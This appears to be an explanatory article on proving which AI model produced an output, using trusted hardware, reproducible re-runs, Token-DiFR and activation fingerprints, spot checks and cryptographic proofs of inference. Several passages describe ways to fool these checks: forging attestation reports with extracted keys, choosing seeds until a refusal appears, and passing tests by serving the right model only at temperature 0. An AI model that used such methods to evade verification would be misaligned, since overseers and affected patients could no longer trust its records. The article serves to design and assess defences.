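A general-purpose serving program loads whichever weight files its operator points it to. Its measurement is the same whether it runs version 4.2 or a cheaper model, so a provider could swap models without invalidating any signature. To rule this out, the measured program has to hash the weights itself and include the hash in what it signs.

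*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes the weights once at startup and reuses the hash in every attestation, so it doesn't have to rehash a large file for each request. *KNOX* (2026), a design for running AI models under regulatory rules, also hashes the weights once per run. It then hashes the input and output of each call and concludes that the output came from the model with that weights hash.

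This conclusion depends on the program's code. The chip attests to the measurement, but someone still has to confirm that the program with this measurement answers every request using the files it hashed. Tsyrulnikov adds that the hash identifies the stored files and not the exact computation, because the serving software may compress the weights or take numerical shortcuts. The expert therefore needs both the software's measurement and the weights hash.

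Another approach is to encrypt the weights and give the decryption key only to an approved program. OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company, published a specification for this approach, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements of the programs that may decrypt them. The model's builder and a custodian, who runs the service that holds the key, sign the manifest.

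*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The program requests access from the custodian's service, called a key broker, which sends back a nonce. The program then returns a hardware report that covers the nonce, the program's measurement and a newly made public key. If the report passes the broker's checks, the broker encrypts the decryption key so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Someone who submitted another machine's report as their own would therefore receive a key they couldn't use.

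The public demonstration does much less than this. As OPAQUE's Imran Siddique explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, it requests the key with an approved measurement, which succeeds, and again with a changed one, which fails. But the hardware evidence is synthetic, the key is a placeholder and no model is involved. Pogorelec reports that the broker and the program run inside one ordinary Python process. The specification's 91 tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on graphics chips. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on a real NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public version tests only the logic of the rules.

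Siddique told Pogorelec that the scheme "protects the model from the customer", so evidence for patients is at most a by-product. A signed record of the key release would show that an approved program was able to open version 4.2. It wouldn't show that the program used version 4.2 on the patient's file, unless the program can't load anything else. Siddique also warns that approving a measurement doesn't make the software safe. An approved program with a function that exports the weights can still export them.

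### From the program to the signing key

Suppose the patient's expert receives a receipt with the right weights hash, along with a genuine hardware report for the approved program. The provider could have started the approved program once, kept the report, and signed the receipt on an office laptop with an unrelated key. The signatures on the report and the receipt would both be valid, but nothing would show that the approved program had signed the receipt.

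To link receipts to the hardware report, the approved program creates the receipt key inside the TEE and puts the public half into the report before the chip signs it. Tsyrulnikov specifies how to do this on two platforms. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, the public key goes into a field that Amazon's security module signs along with the measurements. On Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, the report has only 64 bytes for such data. The program fills them with a hash of the public key, a session nonce and several identifying values. The expert recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the one in the report.

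The protection lasts only while the private key stays inside the program. Tsyrulnikov describes an attacker who extracts the key, obtains a fresh hardware report for different software, and signs receipts that point to the new report. A checker can detect this by looking for the receipt key in the report, because the new report doesn't contain it. Checking only the receipt's signature and the report's hash would miss the attack. The draft also forbids using the receipt key for any other purpose, so that nobody can pass off a signature made for another protocol as a receipt.

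Even with the key in place, a verifier still has to trust the provider to some extent. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) assumes that the provider sets up the TEE correctly and operates it honestly, but can't later tamper with signed outputs undetected. This assumption is reasonable if the concern is an insurer rewriting last year's records, but weaker if the provider itself planned to cheat from the start.

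### From the processor to the graphics chip

Large models do nearly all their arithmetic on graphics chips (GPUs), and a report from an Intel or AMD processor doesn't cover the GPU. If the GPU runs in its ordinary mode, whoever controls the machine may be able to read or alter the weights and results once they leave the processor. A receipt could then contain the correct weights hash from a properly measured program while the GPU computed with different weights. Tsyrulnikov therefore forbids presenting a receipt made under his draft as evidence that the GPU was in a confidential mode.

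NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential computing mode that extends the processor's protection to the GPU. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain how it works. The GPU starts in a confidential state and encrypts the data it exchanges with the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) and with other GPUs. A verifier checks a report from the processor and another from the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of evidence passes verification.

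The reports also have to come from the same machine. Otherwise, a provider could combine a processor report from one server with a GPU report from another. *KNOX* therefore claims that the output came from a model inside a TEE paired with the particular GPU that produced the report. The receipt format in Tsyrulnikov's draft has no place for GPU evidence, so an insurer that uses it must store the GPU report separately and keep its own proof that the report belongs with the receipt.

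### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, measured how much the protection slows a server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs by running the same models with it on and off. With well-configured software, it reduced output by about 1 to 3 percent. For MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, the reduction was about 1.5 percent on four GPUs and 3 percent on eight. With standard software, the reduction could reach 30 to 40 percent. The protection slowed training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13 percent.

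The protection barely slows the arithmetic. Most of the slowdown comes from communication, because each command from the processor to the GPU travels through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. A model generates text in many small steps, and each step can involve well over a hundred commands. In a simulated step with about 181 commands, sending them one at a time made the protected run take 2.41 times as long as the unprotected one. When the software recorded the whole step in advance and sent it as a unit, the ratio fell to 1.04.

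Protection slowed older hardware more. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Anonym, a Mozilla company, tested a single H100 on Google Cloud. With protection on, users waited 21.8 percent longer for the first word from Mistral-7B and 27.8 percent longer with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. Total output fell by 15.0 and 17.5 percent, respectively. The paper gives 17.7 and 21.1 percent because it divides the loss by the lower, protected figure. Protection also meant that the larger model reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of about 40.

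An insurer can't assume these numbers apply to it, because its workload is unusual in pairing a long medical file as input with a short recommendation as output. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that on an H200 the overhead shrinks as inputs get longer and as the GPU handles more requests at once. On the B200 server, however, overhead was high for long inputs with short outputs, because the GPUs exchange a lot of encrypted data while they read the input. Asad and Grunseid also left out the time for attestation and startup. Still, even a 40 percent overhead on a few seconds of computing costs little compared with a doctor's time, so price is a poor reason for an insurer to do without attestation.

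### Who offers it

The best-known deployments protect the privacy of phone users. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses servers with Apple's own chips to handle AI requests that are too demanding for the phone. Apple publishes the software images its servers run, so researchers can examine them, and records the images' measurements in a public log. The phone sends data only to a server whose attested software appears in that log.

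Meta built WhatsApp's Private Processing, which can summarise a user's messages, in a similar way. The app compares the server's measurement with a list that an outside company keeps. Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, runs on Google's own AI chips and also uses attestation. At launch, outsiders had to rely mainly on a review by the security firm NCC Group, which they could not repeat themselves.

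These services assure users, when they send data, that the server runs known software that won't leak it. They don't provide the signed record the patient needs, showing which model wrote which answer. All three companies promise to discard each request after answering it. This protects privacy but would leave a court with nothing to examine. An insurer could reuse the hardware and the public logs, but it would have to add receipts and keep the medical file itself.

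An insurer that buys access to a leading commercial model can't get even the live check. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock do not offer TEE-protected inference through their interfaces, although both companies sell the underlying technology. Anthropic and OpenAI document no confidential inference. The paper describes this as a product gap rather than a scientific one, and expects that providers could comply if a regulator required attestation within two or three years. *Referential Security* is less optimistic, noting that systems for managing keys at commercial scale don't yet exist for AI.

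For now, the practical option is to run a model with public weights on a rented confidential machine, as Wang and colleagues did. The insurer then chooses the software and weights, while a cloud company keeps the hardware.

### Forged reports for about $1,000

In September and October 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on TEEs that require physical access to the machine: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. TEE.fail works against the current generation of Intel and AMD protections, and the equipment for it costs less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

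A successful attacker can obtain a genuine attestation key and use it to sign a report with any measurement. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard verification gave it the highest trust level. SecurityWeek reports that stolen keys also undermine NVIDIA's GPU attestation, so an attacker can run AI software without protection and still present evidence that it was protected.

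This weakens any proof of honesty that an insurer offers from a server on its own premises. The insurer has access to the server and a motive to cheat, and $1,000 is less than the cost of the surgery. After the complaint arrives, it could forge a report showing that the approved program was running on the day of the refusal. If an independent party had timestamped the report on that day, the insurer would have had to plan the fraud in advance.

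The chip makers don't regard any of this as a defect. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. In an earlier statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said it did not plan to list them in the public vulnerability register. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position, and AMD plans no mitigations.

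Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" that TEEs are supposed to protect against. The chip makers can point to technical documents that exclude physical attacks, but buyers often hear that TEEs protect against them. Asad and Grunseid, for example, list people with physical access among those who can read an unprotected model, then write that confidential computing closes this gap.

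Revoking a stolen key helps only after someone has discovered the theft. The TEE.fail researchers had set up a public bot that produced forged reports with a genuine key, and in November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that checkers would reject those reports. A checker with an old list would still accept them. Pogorelec notes that a checker can't tell from a valid signature whether the key is authorised or an attacker has extracted it, so an undetected thief can keep using the key.

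### Proving where the machine is

The usual reply is that few attackers can get near a server in a large cloud company's data centre. *Physical integrity*, whose author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that relies on TEEs, describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. An intruder or a dishonest employee would have to bring in equipment, install it on a live machine and leave without anyone noticing or talking. This is a good argument that the insurer couldn't carry out such an attack, since it can't enter its cloud supplier's building.

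Physical custody of the machine doesn't help if the cloud company is dishonest or if a software flaw allows an attack without physical access. Tom's Hardware describes one such flaw, published in 2026, that let a malicious cloud host forge AMD attestation reports.

The patient also needs evidence that the server was in a guarded building. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) observes that attestations contain no information about who operates the machine. *Physical integrity* gives the example of Google's confidential machines. Google publishes their firmware, so anyone can run it on an Intel server in a basement and get an attestation that looks as if it came from Google's data centre.

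According to the same article, Amazon's and Microsoft's attestations include the company's signature, which ties the machine to its cloud. Google's attestations for ordinary confidential machines had no such signature when the article appeared, but its Confidential Space service, which runs customers' packaged programs, does issue signed tokens. In all three clouds, the customer still has to trust the operator, because an outsider can't fully check the software underneath the customer's program.

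Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement is a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies the format. The endorsement pairs the machine's identifier with the owner's name, preferably an internet domain. The verifier checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation evidence and passes the owner's name to the relying party. The signer is either the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager, not Intel, so relying parties have to decide whose endorsements to trust.

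An endorsement identifies the machine's owner but doesn't show that the owner guards the building. The patient can reasonably infer guards and locks if the owner is a large cloud company, but if it is the insurer, the patient learns that the party under suspicion had physical access to the machine.

The format is still new. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announced the first release of a tool for creating endorsements. That release could extract a machine's identifier. By July 23, 2026, when Intel submitted the current draft to the IETF, the company had open-source tools to build, sign and check complete endorsements. The draft lists only Intel's implementations. The endorsement is also delivered separately from the attestation. *Physical integrity* calls this an obstacle because cloud companies may not want to build a delivery system that a later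 Intel release would make redundant. Its author knew of no equivalent for AMD's chips.

Others have tried to establish custody without waiting for Intel. Flashbots, which runs blockchain services in TEEs, designed a protocol that combines evidence from the chip maker and the data-centre operator. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls particular hardware. This method doesn't need the operator's signature, but the witnesses have to check each processor separately, and *Physical integrity* found that the project's public register was not yet searchable.

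Each Intel endorsement has a start and an end date, five years apart by default, and the draft provides no way to revoke a single endorsement early. This weakness matters for old records. The draft recommends a factory reset when a machine changes hands, because the reset creates a new identifier and makes the old endorsement useless. If a cloud company sells a used server without resetting it, the buyer could have a machine that still has a valid endorsement in the cloud company's name.

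## Showing which model ran by re-running and sampling

Re-running is done after the model has produced its output and needs no special chip, unlike trusted hardware, which produces its evidence while the model runs. An expert loads claims-review 4.2, gives it the same medical file and instructions, and compares the new recommendation with the old one. A word-for-word match over several paragraphs would be good evidence for the insurer. A mismatch does not by itself prove that a different model ran, because a server running the same version often gives different answers to the same request.

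### Why the same request gives different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it scores every possible next token. Most services then choose among the high-scoring tokens partly at random. An expert can turn off this randomness by making the software always take the top-scoring token, a setting known as greedy decoding or temperature 0, but the answers still vary.

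The remaining cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then the 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

The order depends on how busy the server is. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the GPU splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two processing units and four numbers to add. If a request runs alone, the GPU keeps both units busy by giving each of them half the sum, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). If four requests run together, each unit takes whole requests and adds each request's numbers one after another, as ((a + b) + c) +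 d. The patient's file can therefore produce a different result because other users sent requests at the same time.

Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with greedy decoding. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Each run then continued from its own wording, so the texts diverged further.

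Thinking Machines Lab showed that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel units finish is mostly not why a model's output varies between runs, though many engineers had thought it was. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives identical bits every time. This helps auditors, because a provider can record the batch size, which does affect the output, but can't record random variation in timing.

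These differences can change the final answer. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server, and a model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. An insurer's model might likewise refuse a borderline claim when the server is busy and approve it when the server is quiet, even though nobody has cheated. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the GPUs also affect answers. The problem is worst in models that reason at length, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

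### Fixing the order of addition

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. The batch-invariant kernels were slower than ordinary ones. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

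The idea spread quickly. vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, now offer deterministic modes, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into its V4 model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal, but others have measured much more:

- LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34 percent and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.
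- *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output forces the slower kernels on the whole batch, which cut the server's total output by 56 percent.
- In November 2026, Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the normal modes.

Their own system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and fixes only the choices between them that depend on the batch. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal. Zhao and colleagues also keep most of the fast kernels, but process each prompt alone and then pad every batch to the same size while the model generates its output. If such systems work as well outside the laboratory, insurers will have little reason to give up reproducible output for speed.

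The deterministic modes can also fail to reproduce an output exactly. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) varied the batch size, the way the server splits long prompts, and its reuse of earlier computation. Three of the four deterministic configurations they tried gave identical bits throughout with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four gave mismatches in every kind of test with Gemma 3 4B. Their own software, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons and comes with a computer-checked proof, but the guarantee holds only for one fixed combination of hardware and software. An expert who re-runs the refusal eighteen months later would therefore need the same type of GPU and the old software.

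Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, proposes recording the conditions instead of controlling them. Ordinary serving software gave identical bits whenever the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs and batch size were the same, except with one kernel for compressed models that added numbers in an unpredictable order. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, so the provider needs to log only one extra whole number for each pass through the model.

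In Cankaya's experiments, the contents of the other requests in the batch never affected the result, so the insurer could have the refusal re-run without handing over other patients' files. However, some models route tokens through specialised sub-networks of limited capacity, and in those models the contents of other requests can affect the result. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the results of four types of NVIDIA GPU, bit for bit, on an ordinary processor. So far it has done this for a complete pass through a small model, with 4 billion weights. If it works for larger models, an auditor won't need to find a retired chip that still works.

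### Token-DiFR: scoring a text token by token

Exact re-running fails if any of these details is missing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called Token-DiFR that tolerates rounding differences but still detects a different model. It also works on randomly sampled text if the verifier knows the seed, the number that determines which random numbers the software generates.

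Most serving software samples with a method called the Gumbel-Max trick. The model's raw score for each token is its logit. The software draws a random number for each token from a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, and multiplies it by the temperature T, which sets how much influence chance has. It adds the result to the logit and picks the token with the highest total:

total = logit + T × noise

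Since the seed fixes the noise, the provider's totals and the verifier's can differ only because their logits differ.

The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's finished text through a trusted copy of the model in one pass. This gives the logits at every position, each based on the words the provider returned. An early difference therefore doesn't affect everything after it, as it would if the verifier generated a new text. Processing a finished text is also often three to five times faster than generating one.

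Suppose the recommendation begins "The requested surgery is" and the temperature is 1. With invented numbers, the verifier's three leading candidates for the next token might be:

| Token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 3.20 | 0.41 | 3.61 |
| excluded | 2.90 | 0.69 | 3.59 |
| covered | 2.50 | −0.35 | 2.15 |

The score for a position is the highest total minus the total of the token in the provider's text. If the text continues with "not", the score is 0. If it continues with "excluded", the score is 0.02, and rounding could easily have reversed the order of such close totals. If it continues with "covered", the score is 1.46, which rounding is unlikely to explain. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B honestly on matching hardware, only about one token in 1,000 scored above 0.12. The service's settings rule out all but the most likely candidates,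 and a token they rule out would get an infinite score, so the verifier caps the score at a chosen maximum.

One strange token in a text of several hundred proves little, so the verifier averages the scores of all the tokens and flags the text if the average exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, it first scores outputs from machines it trusts and finds a value that their averages rarely exceed. Suppose the threshold is 0.01. A 300-token text in which one token scores 1.46 and the rest score 0 averages 0.005 and passes. If ten tokens score 1.46, the average is 0.049 and the text is flagged.

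Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98 percent of tokens match between an honest provider and the verifier, though the rate was only 95 to 97 percent in some of their honest set-ups with the model Qwen3-30B-A3B. A high match rate doesn't by itself show that the provider is honest, because most words in a text are easy to predict. A copy of the same model compressed to 4 bits still matched on 93 percent of tokens, and the full model with the wrong seed matched on 85 percent. The evidence comes from the few tokens that don't match and from how large their scores are.

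Their main measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from the wrong set-up scores higher than a randomly chosen honest batch. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. For the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the AUC was above 0.999 with batches of 300 tokens. An insurer facing a fraud accusation would care more about false alarms. When the researchers counted only thresholds that flag at most 1 percent of honest batches, the AUC was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 0.79 with 100. The test could therefore provide some evidence about which model wrote a full page of reasons for the refusal, but almost none if the output was only the word "refuse".

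Smaller changes take more text to detect. Detecting 8-bit compression of the model's working memory typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. When the honest outputs used for comparison came from a mix of GPU types, the standard version of the test couldn't reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even with 10,000 tokens. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough.

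The seed itself needs protection. An insurer that chooses its own seeds could try one after another until the model wrote a refusal, and keep only that run, which would pass the test. To prevent this, someone else has to choose the seed, or the insurer has to commit to it before it sees any output. (A seed that an outsider publishes at a known moment would also help to date the output.)

At temperature 0 there is no noise, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this to test five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's output was close to the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's resembled the 8-bit version that it advertised. The other three differed more, although two of them used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A dishonest service could pass this test by running the right model at temperature 0 and a cheaper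 one at other temperatures.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

For short texts, a model's activations are better evidence of which model ran than its words. Activations are the numbers each layer produces at every position in the text, usually 4,096 or more per layer. The provider can save a compressed version of one layer's activations at one position, called a fingerprint, and the verifier can recompute it later from the same text.

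Karvonen and colleagues compare their method, Activation-DiFR, with an earlier one, TOPLOC, which records the positions and sizes of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Activation-DiFR instead multiplies all of that layer's activations by a random matrix that the provider and verifier both generate from a shared seed. In the main experiments, this left 2 to 32 numbers per token. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so if the provider's short list is close to the verifier's, the full lists were almost certainly close too. Activation-DiFR detected the 4-bit copy with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, and needed 25 to 75 percent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

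Neither method needs the sampling seed, because both check only that the model processed the text. For the same reason, neither can show that the model chose the words. An employee of the insurer could write a refusal by hand, run it through the genuine version 4.2 and save the activations, and the fingerprint would match.

This trick doesn't save a provider money, since it would still have to run the expensive model, but it greatly helps an insurer that wants a particular answer. The trick is harder to use against Token-DiFR, because the employee's words would often not have the highest totals under the agreed seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

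### What a spot check can show

An auditor of a whole service doesn't have to re-run every output. Let f be the share of outputs that came from the wrong model, and n the number of outputs that the auditor picks at random. Each pick is genuine with probability 1 − f, so all n are genuine with probability (1 − f)^n. The probability of finding at least one substitution is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If the provider substituted 5 percent of outputs, an auditor who checks 100 outputs has a 99.4 percent chance of finding at least one substitution. If the provider substituted 1 percent, the chance is 63 percent, and the auditor needs to check 299 outputs to raise it to 95 percent. If the provider substituted 0.1 percent, a 95 percent chance requires 2,995 checks.

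The formula assumes a perfect test. If the test detects only 70 percent of substituted outputs, the 63 percent chance of catching a substitution falls to 50 percent. False alarms are a bigger problem. If the test wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine outputs, an honest service has a 63 percent chance of at least one alarm in 100 audits. An auditor should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to look closer, ideally with an exact re-run, and not as proof of cheating. The provider must also commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will pick, or it could quietly correct those.

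Suppose an auditor checked 100 of the insurer's 10,000 recommendations from last year with a perfect test and found nothing wrong. The auditor could say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 percent came from another model. A regulator would find that useful, but nearly 300 recommendations could still have come from another model, including the patient's. If the insurer had used another model only for the patient's claim, the audit would have had a 1 percent chance of including it, so the patient needs someone to re-run the disputed refusal itself.

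### Who can re-run the model

That person needs the weights, the full prompt that the insurer's software sent, the output, the sampling settings and the seed. An exact re-run also requires the batch size and the hardware and software details. The AIR receipt has no field for the seed or the batch size, so the insurer would have to store both elsewhere. If the insurer kept only the medical file and the letter, nobody could repeat the run.

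When the weights are public, the patient's own expert can download them, check them against the hashes in the model manifest and run the test. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so the computing for one medical file would cost far less than the expert's time.

When the weights are secret, outsiders can't use Model Equality Testing or either DiFR method. The provider can still test its own service, which might have exposed Anthropic's 2025 bugs sooner, but the patient has little reason to accept the provider's word. For an independent test, either an outside auditor has to work on the provider's premises, or the provider has to place a copy of the weights in escrow with a neutral custodian, who runs the model when a court or regulator asks and reports only the result.

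An escrow custodian must check the deposited files against the provider's published commitment when they arrive, since the provider could otherwise deposit a different model. It must keep the old software and a suitable machine for as long as patients can bring disputes, even if the provider has retired that version. The custodian will also see the patient's medical file, so the patient has to trust it to keep the file private as well as to re-run the model correctly. Cryptographic proofs avoid sharing the weights but take much more computation.

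### Checking part of a run

An auditor who has the weights may still not want to re-run a very large model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a small random part of the run instead. The provider puts all the activations from the run in a Merkle tree and sends the verifier the root hash, so it can't change them later without being detected. The verifier picks one number in the output at random, requests the activations that fed into it, and recalculates it with the correct weights. It then picks one of those activations and repeats the check, working back through the layers to the input.

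The check follows a path from output to input because two models' activations usually differ noticeably only in the later layers. The researchers had first considered checking activations at random, but a check in an early layer would tend to pass even if the provider had swapped the model. The provider can produce the evidence in milliseconds, whereas a full cryptographic proof takes minutes. In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, all of the researchers' attempted forgeries failed. However, their security argument covers only models that behave very differently from the claimed one, so the method might miss a swap between, say, versions 4.1 and 4.2 of a model. The method also reveals some information about the model.

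Anchuri and colleagues also describe a refereed comparison, in which two servers run the same model on the same request. The client assumes at least one is honest but doesn't know which. If the answers agree, the client accepts them. If they differ, a referee asks both servers for their results at the halfway point. If those results match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The referee keeps halving the disputed part until one step remains, then computes that step to find which server was wrong. A run of a million steps takes about 20 rounds.

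Two honest servers would also produce different outputs if they rounded differently, so both must add their numbers in the same order. If the model is public, the insurer could hire two competing cloud companies, at twice the computing cost. A patient who doubted the result would then have to believe that both companies had committed the same fraud. The provider of a closed model would have to license its weights to a rival, because comparing two servers that the provider controls would prove nothing.

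## Showing which model ran with cryptographic proofs

With a cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model), the patient would not have to trust a chip maker, an escrow custodian or a rival cloud company. The provider computes the proof from the run, and anyone can check it later without the weights. The main drawback is that making the proof takes dozens of times as much computing as running the model, even in the fastest systems of 2026 that prove a complete pass through the model.

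Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the output text, W the weights, x the prompt and r the seed for the model's random choices. F is the exact procedure that produces y from W, x and r. The provider must have publicly committed to W beforehand and must not have chosen r. In the dispute, y is the recommendation to refuse, and x is everything the insurer's software sent to the model, including the medical file.

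A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Such a proof would show the patient that weights matching the published commitment produced the refusal, without revealing the weights. Some proofs of inference are not zero-knowledge, which in practice limits them to models with public weights.

### From a neural network to whole numbers

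Proof systems calculate in a finite field. They fix a prime number p and, after every addition or multiplication, keep only the remainder from dividing by p. Most of a language model's computation suits this arithmetic well, because each layer mainly multiplies activations by weights and adds the results. The provider first has to round the weights and activations to whole numbers.

Other steps, such as rounding or turning scores into probabilities, are awkward to express as sums and products. The proof system handles these with a table that lists every permitted input with its output, and the provider proves that each pair it used is in the table. Large models need many of these lookups. Solberg counts about 700 billion for one text of 16,384 tokens and a model with 32 billion weights.

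Remainders also make fraud possible. If p is 1,009, a true sum of 1,014 looks the same as 5, so a provider could change the computation and still satisfy the equations. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a single sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach a quarter of that. Solberg therefore had to prove limits for every operation to rule out any sum that exceeds the prime.

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

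The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a long sum while doing very little of the arithmetic. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where

```
A = 1 2      B = 5 6      C = 19 22
    3 4          7 8          43 50
```

With the prime 1,009, none of the numbers in this example is large enough to wrap around.

1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5. It blends the rows of C by taking the first row plus 3 times the difference between the rows, which gives (91, 106). It blends those two numbers in the same way with 5, and gets 91 + 5 × 15 = 166.
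2. Blending the rows of A with 3 gives (7, 8), and blending the columns of B with 5 gives (10, 12). If C is correct, 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 must equal 166. In a real model this sum has thousands of terms, and the verifier wants to avoid computing it.
3. The provider writes the terms as a polynomial. The expression 7 + k equals 7 when k is 0 and 8 when k is 1, and 10 + 2k equals 10 and 12. Their product is g(k) = 70 + 24k + 2k². The provider sends the three coefficients, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166.
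4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and computes g(4) = 198. It then needs only one blended number from A, which is 7 + 4 = 11, and one from B, which is 10 + 8 = 18. Since 11 × 18 = 198, it accepts.

Suppose the provider changes the 50 in C to 51. The first step gives 181 instead of 166, so the provider has to send a false polynomial whose two values add up to 181. It might try 70 + 24k + 17k². At k = 4 this equals 438, but A and B still give 198, so the verifier rejects the claim. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the chance that a false one passes this step is at most 2 in 1,009. Real systems draw their random numbers from far larger fields. Sable's has about 2^124 elements, which makes the risk negligible.

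The method saves no work on a two-by-two matrix, but it does on large ones. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, whereas sumcheck needs 12 rounds of steps 3 and 4, and each round halves the number of terms.

The verifier still needs the two blended numbers at the end. If a number comes from the weights, the provider supplies it with a short proof that it matches the commitment. If it comes from the activations, it becomes a claim about the previous layer, which the verifier checks in the same way. The verifier works backwards through the layers until it reaches the prompt, which it can read for itself.

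The patient can't send random numbers to a computation that finished eighteen months ago. The provider therefore derives each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far, a technique called the Fiat-Shamir transform. The patient's expert can recompute the hashes at any time.

### What the proofs cost

General-purpose cryptographic proofs of a computation typically take at least 1,000 times as much work as the computation itself, according to Anchuri and colleagues. In 2024, zkLLM took under fifteen minutes to prove each inference for models with up to 13 billion weights. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, tested models the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Solberg reports that these proofs took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor.

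Progress since then has been fast. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. That takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the model normally, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. A one-time commitment to the weights takes another 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.

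Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as Solberg's own software takes to compute it. This ratio is lower than FlashProve's, but the two aren't directly comparable because they have different baselines. Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, which an insurer could easily afford for every claim.

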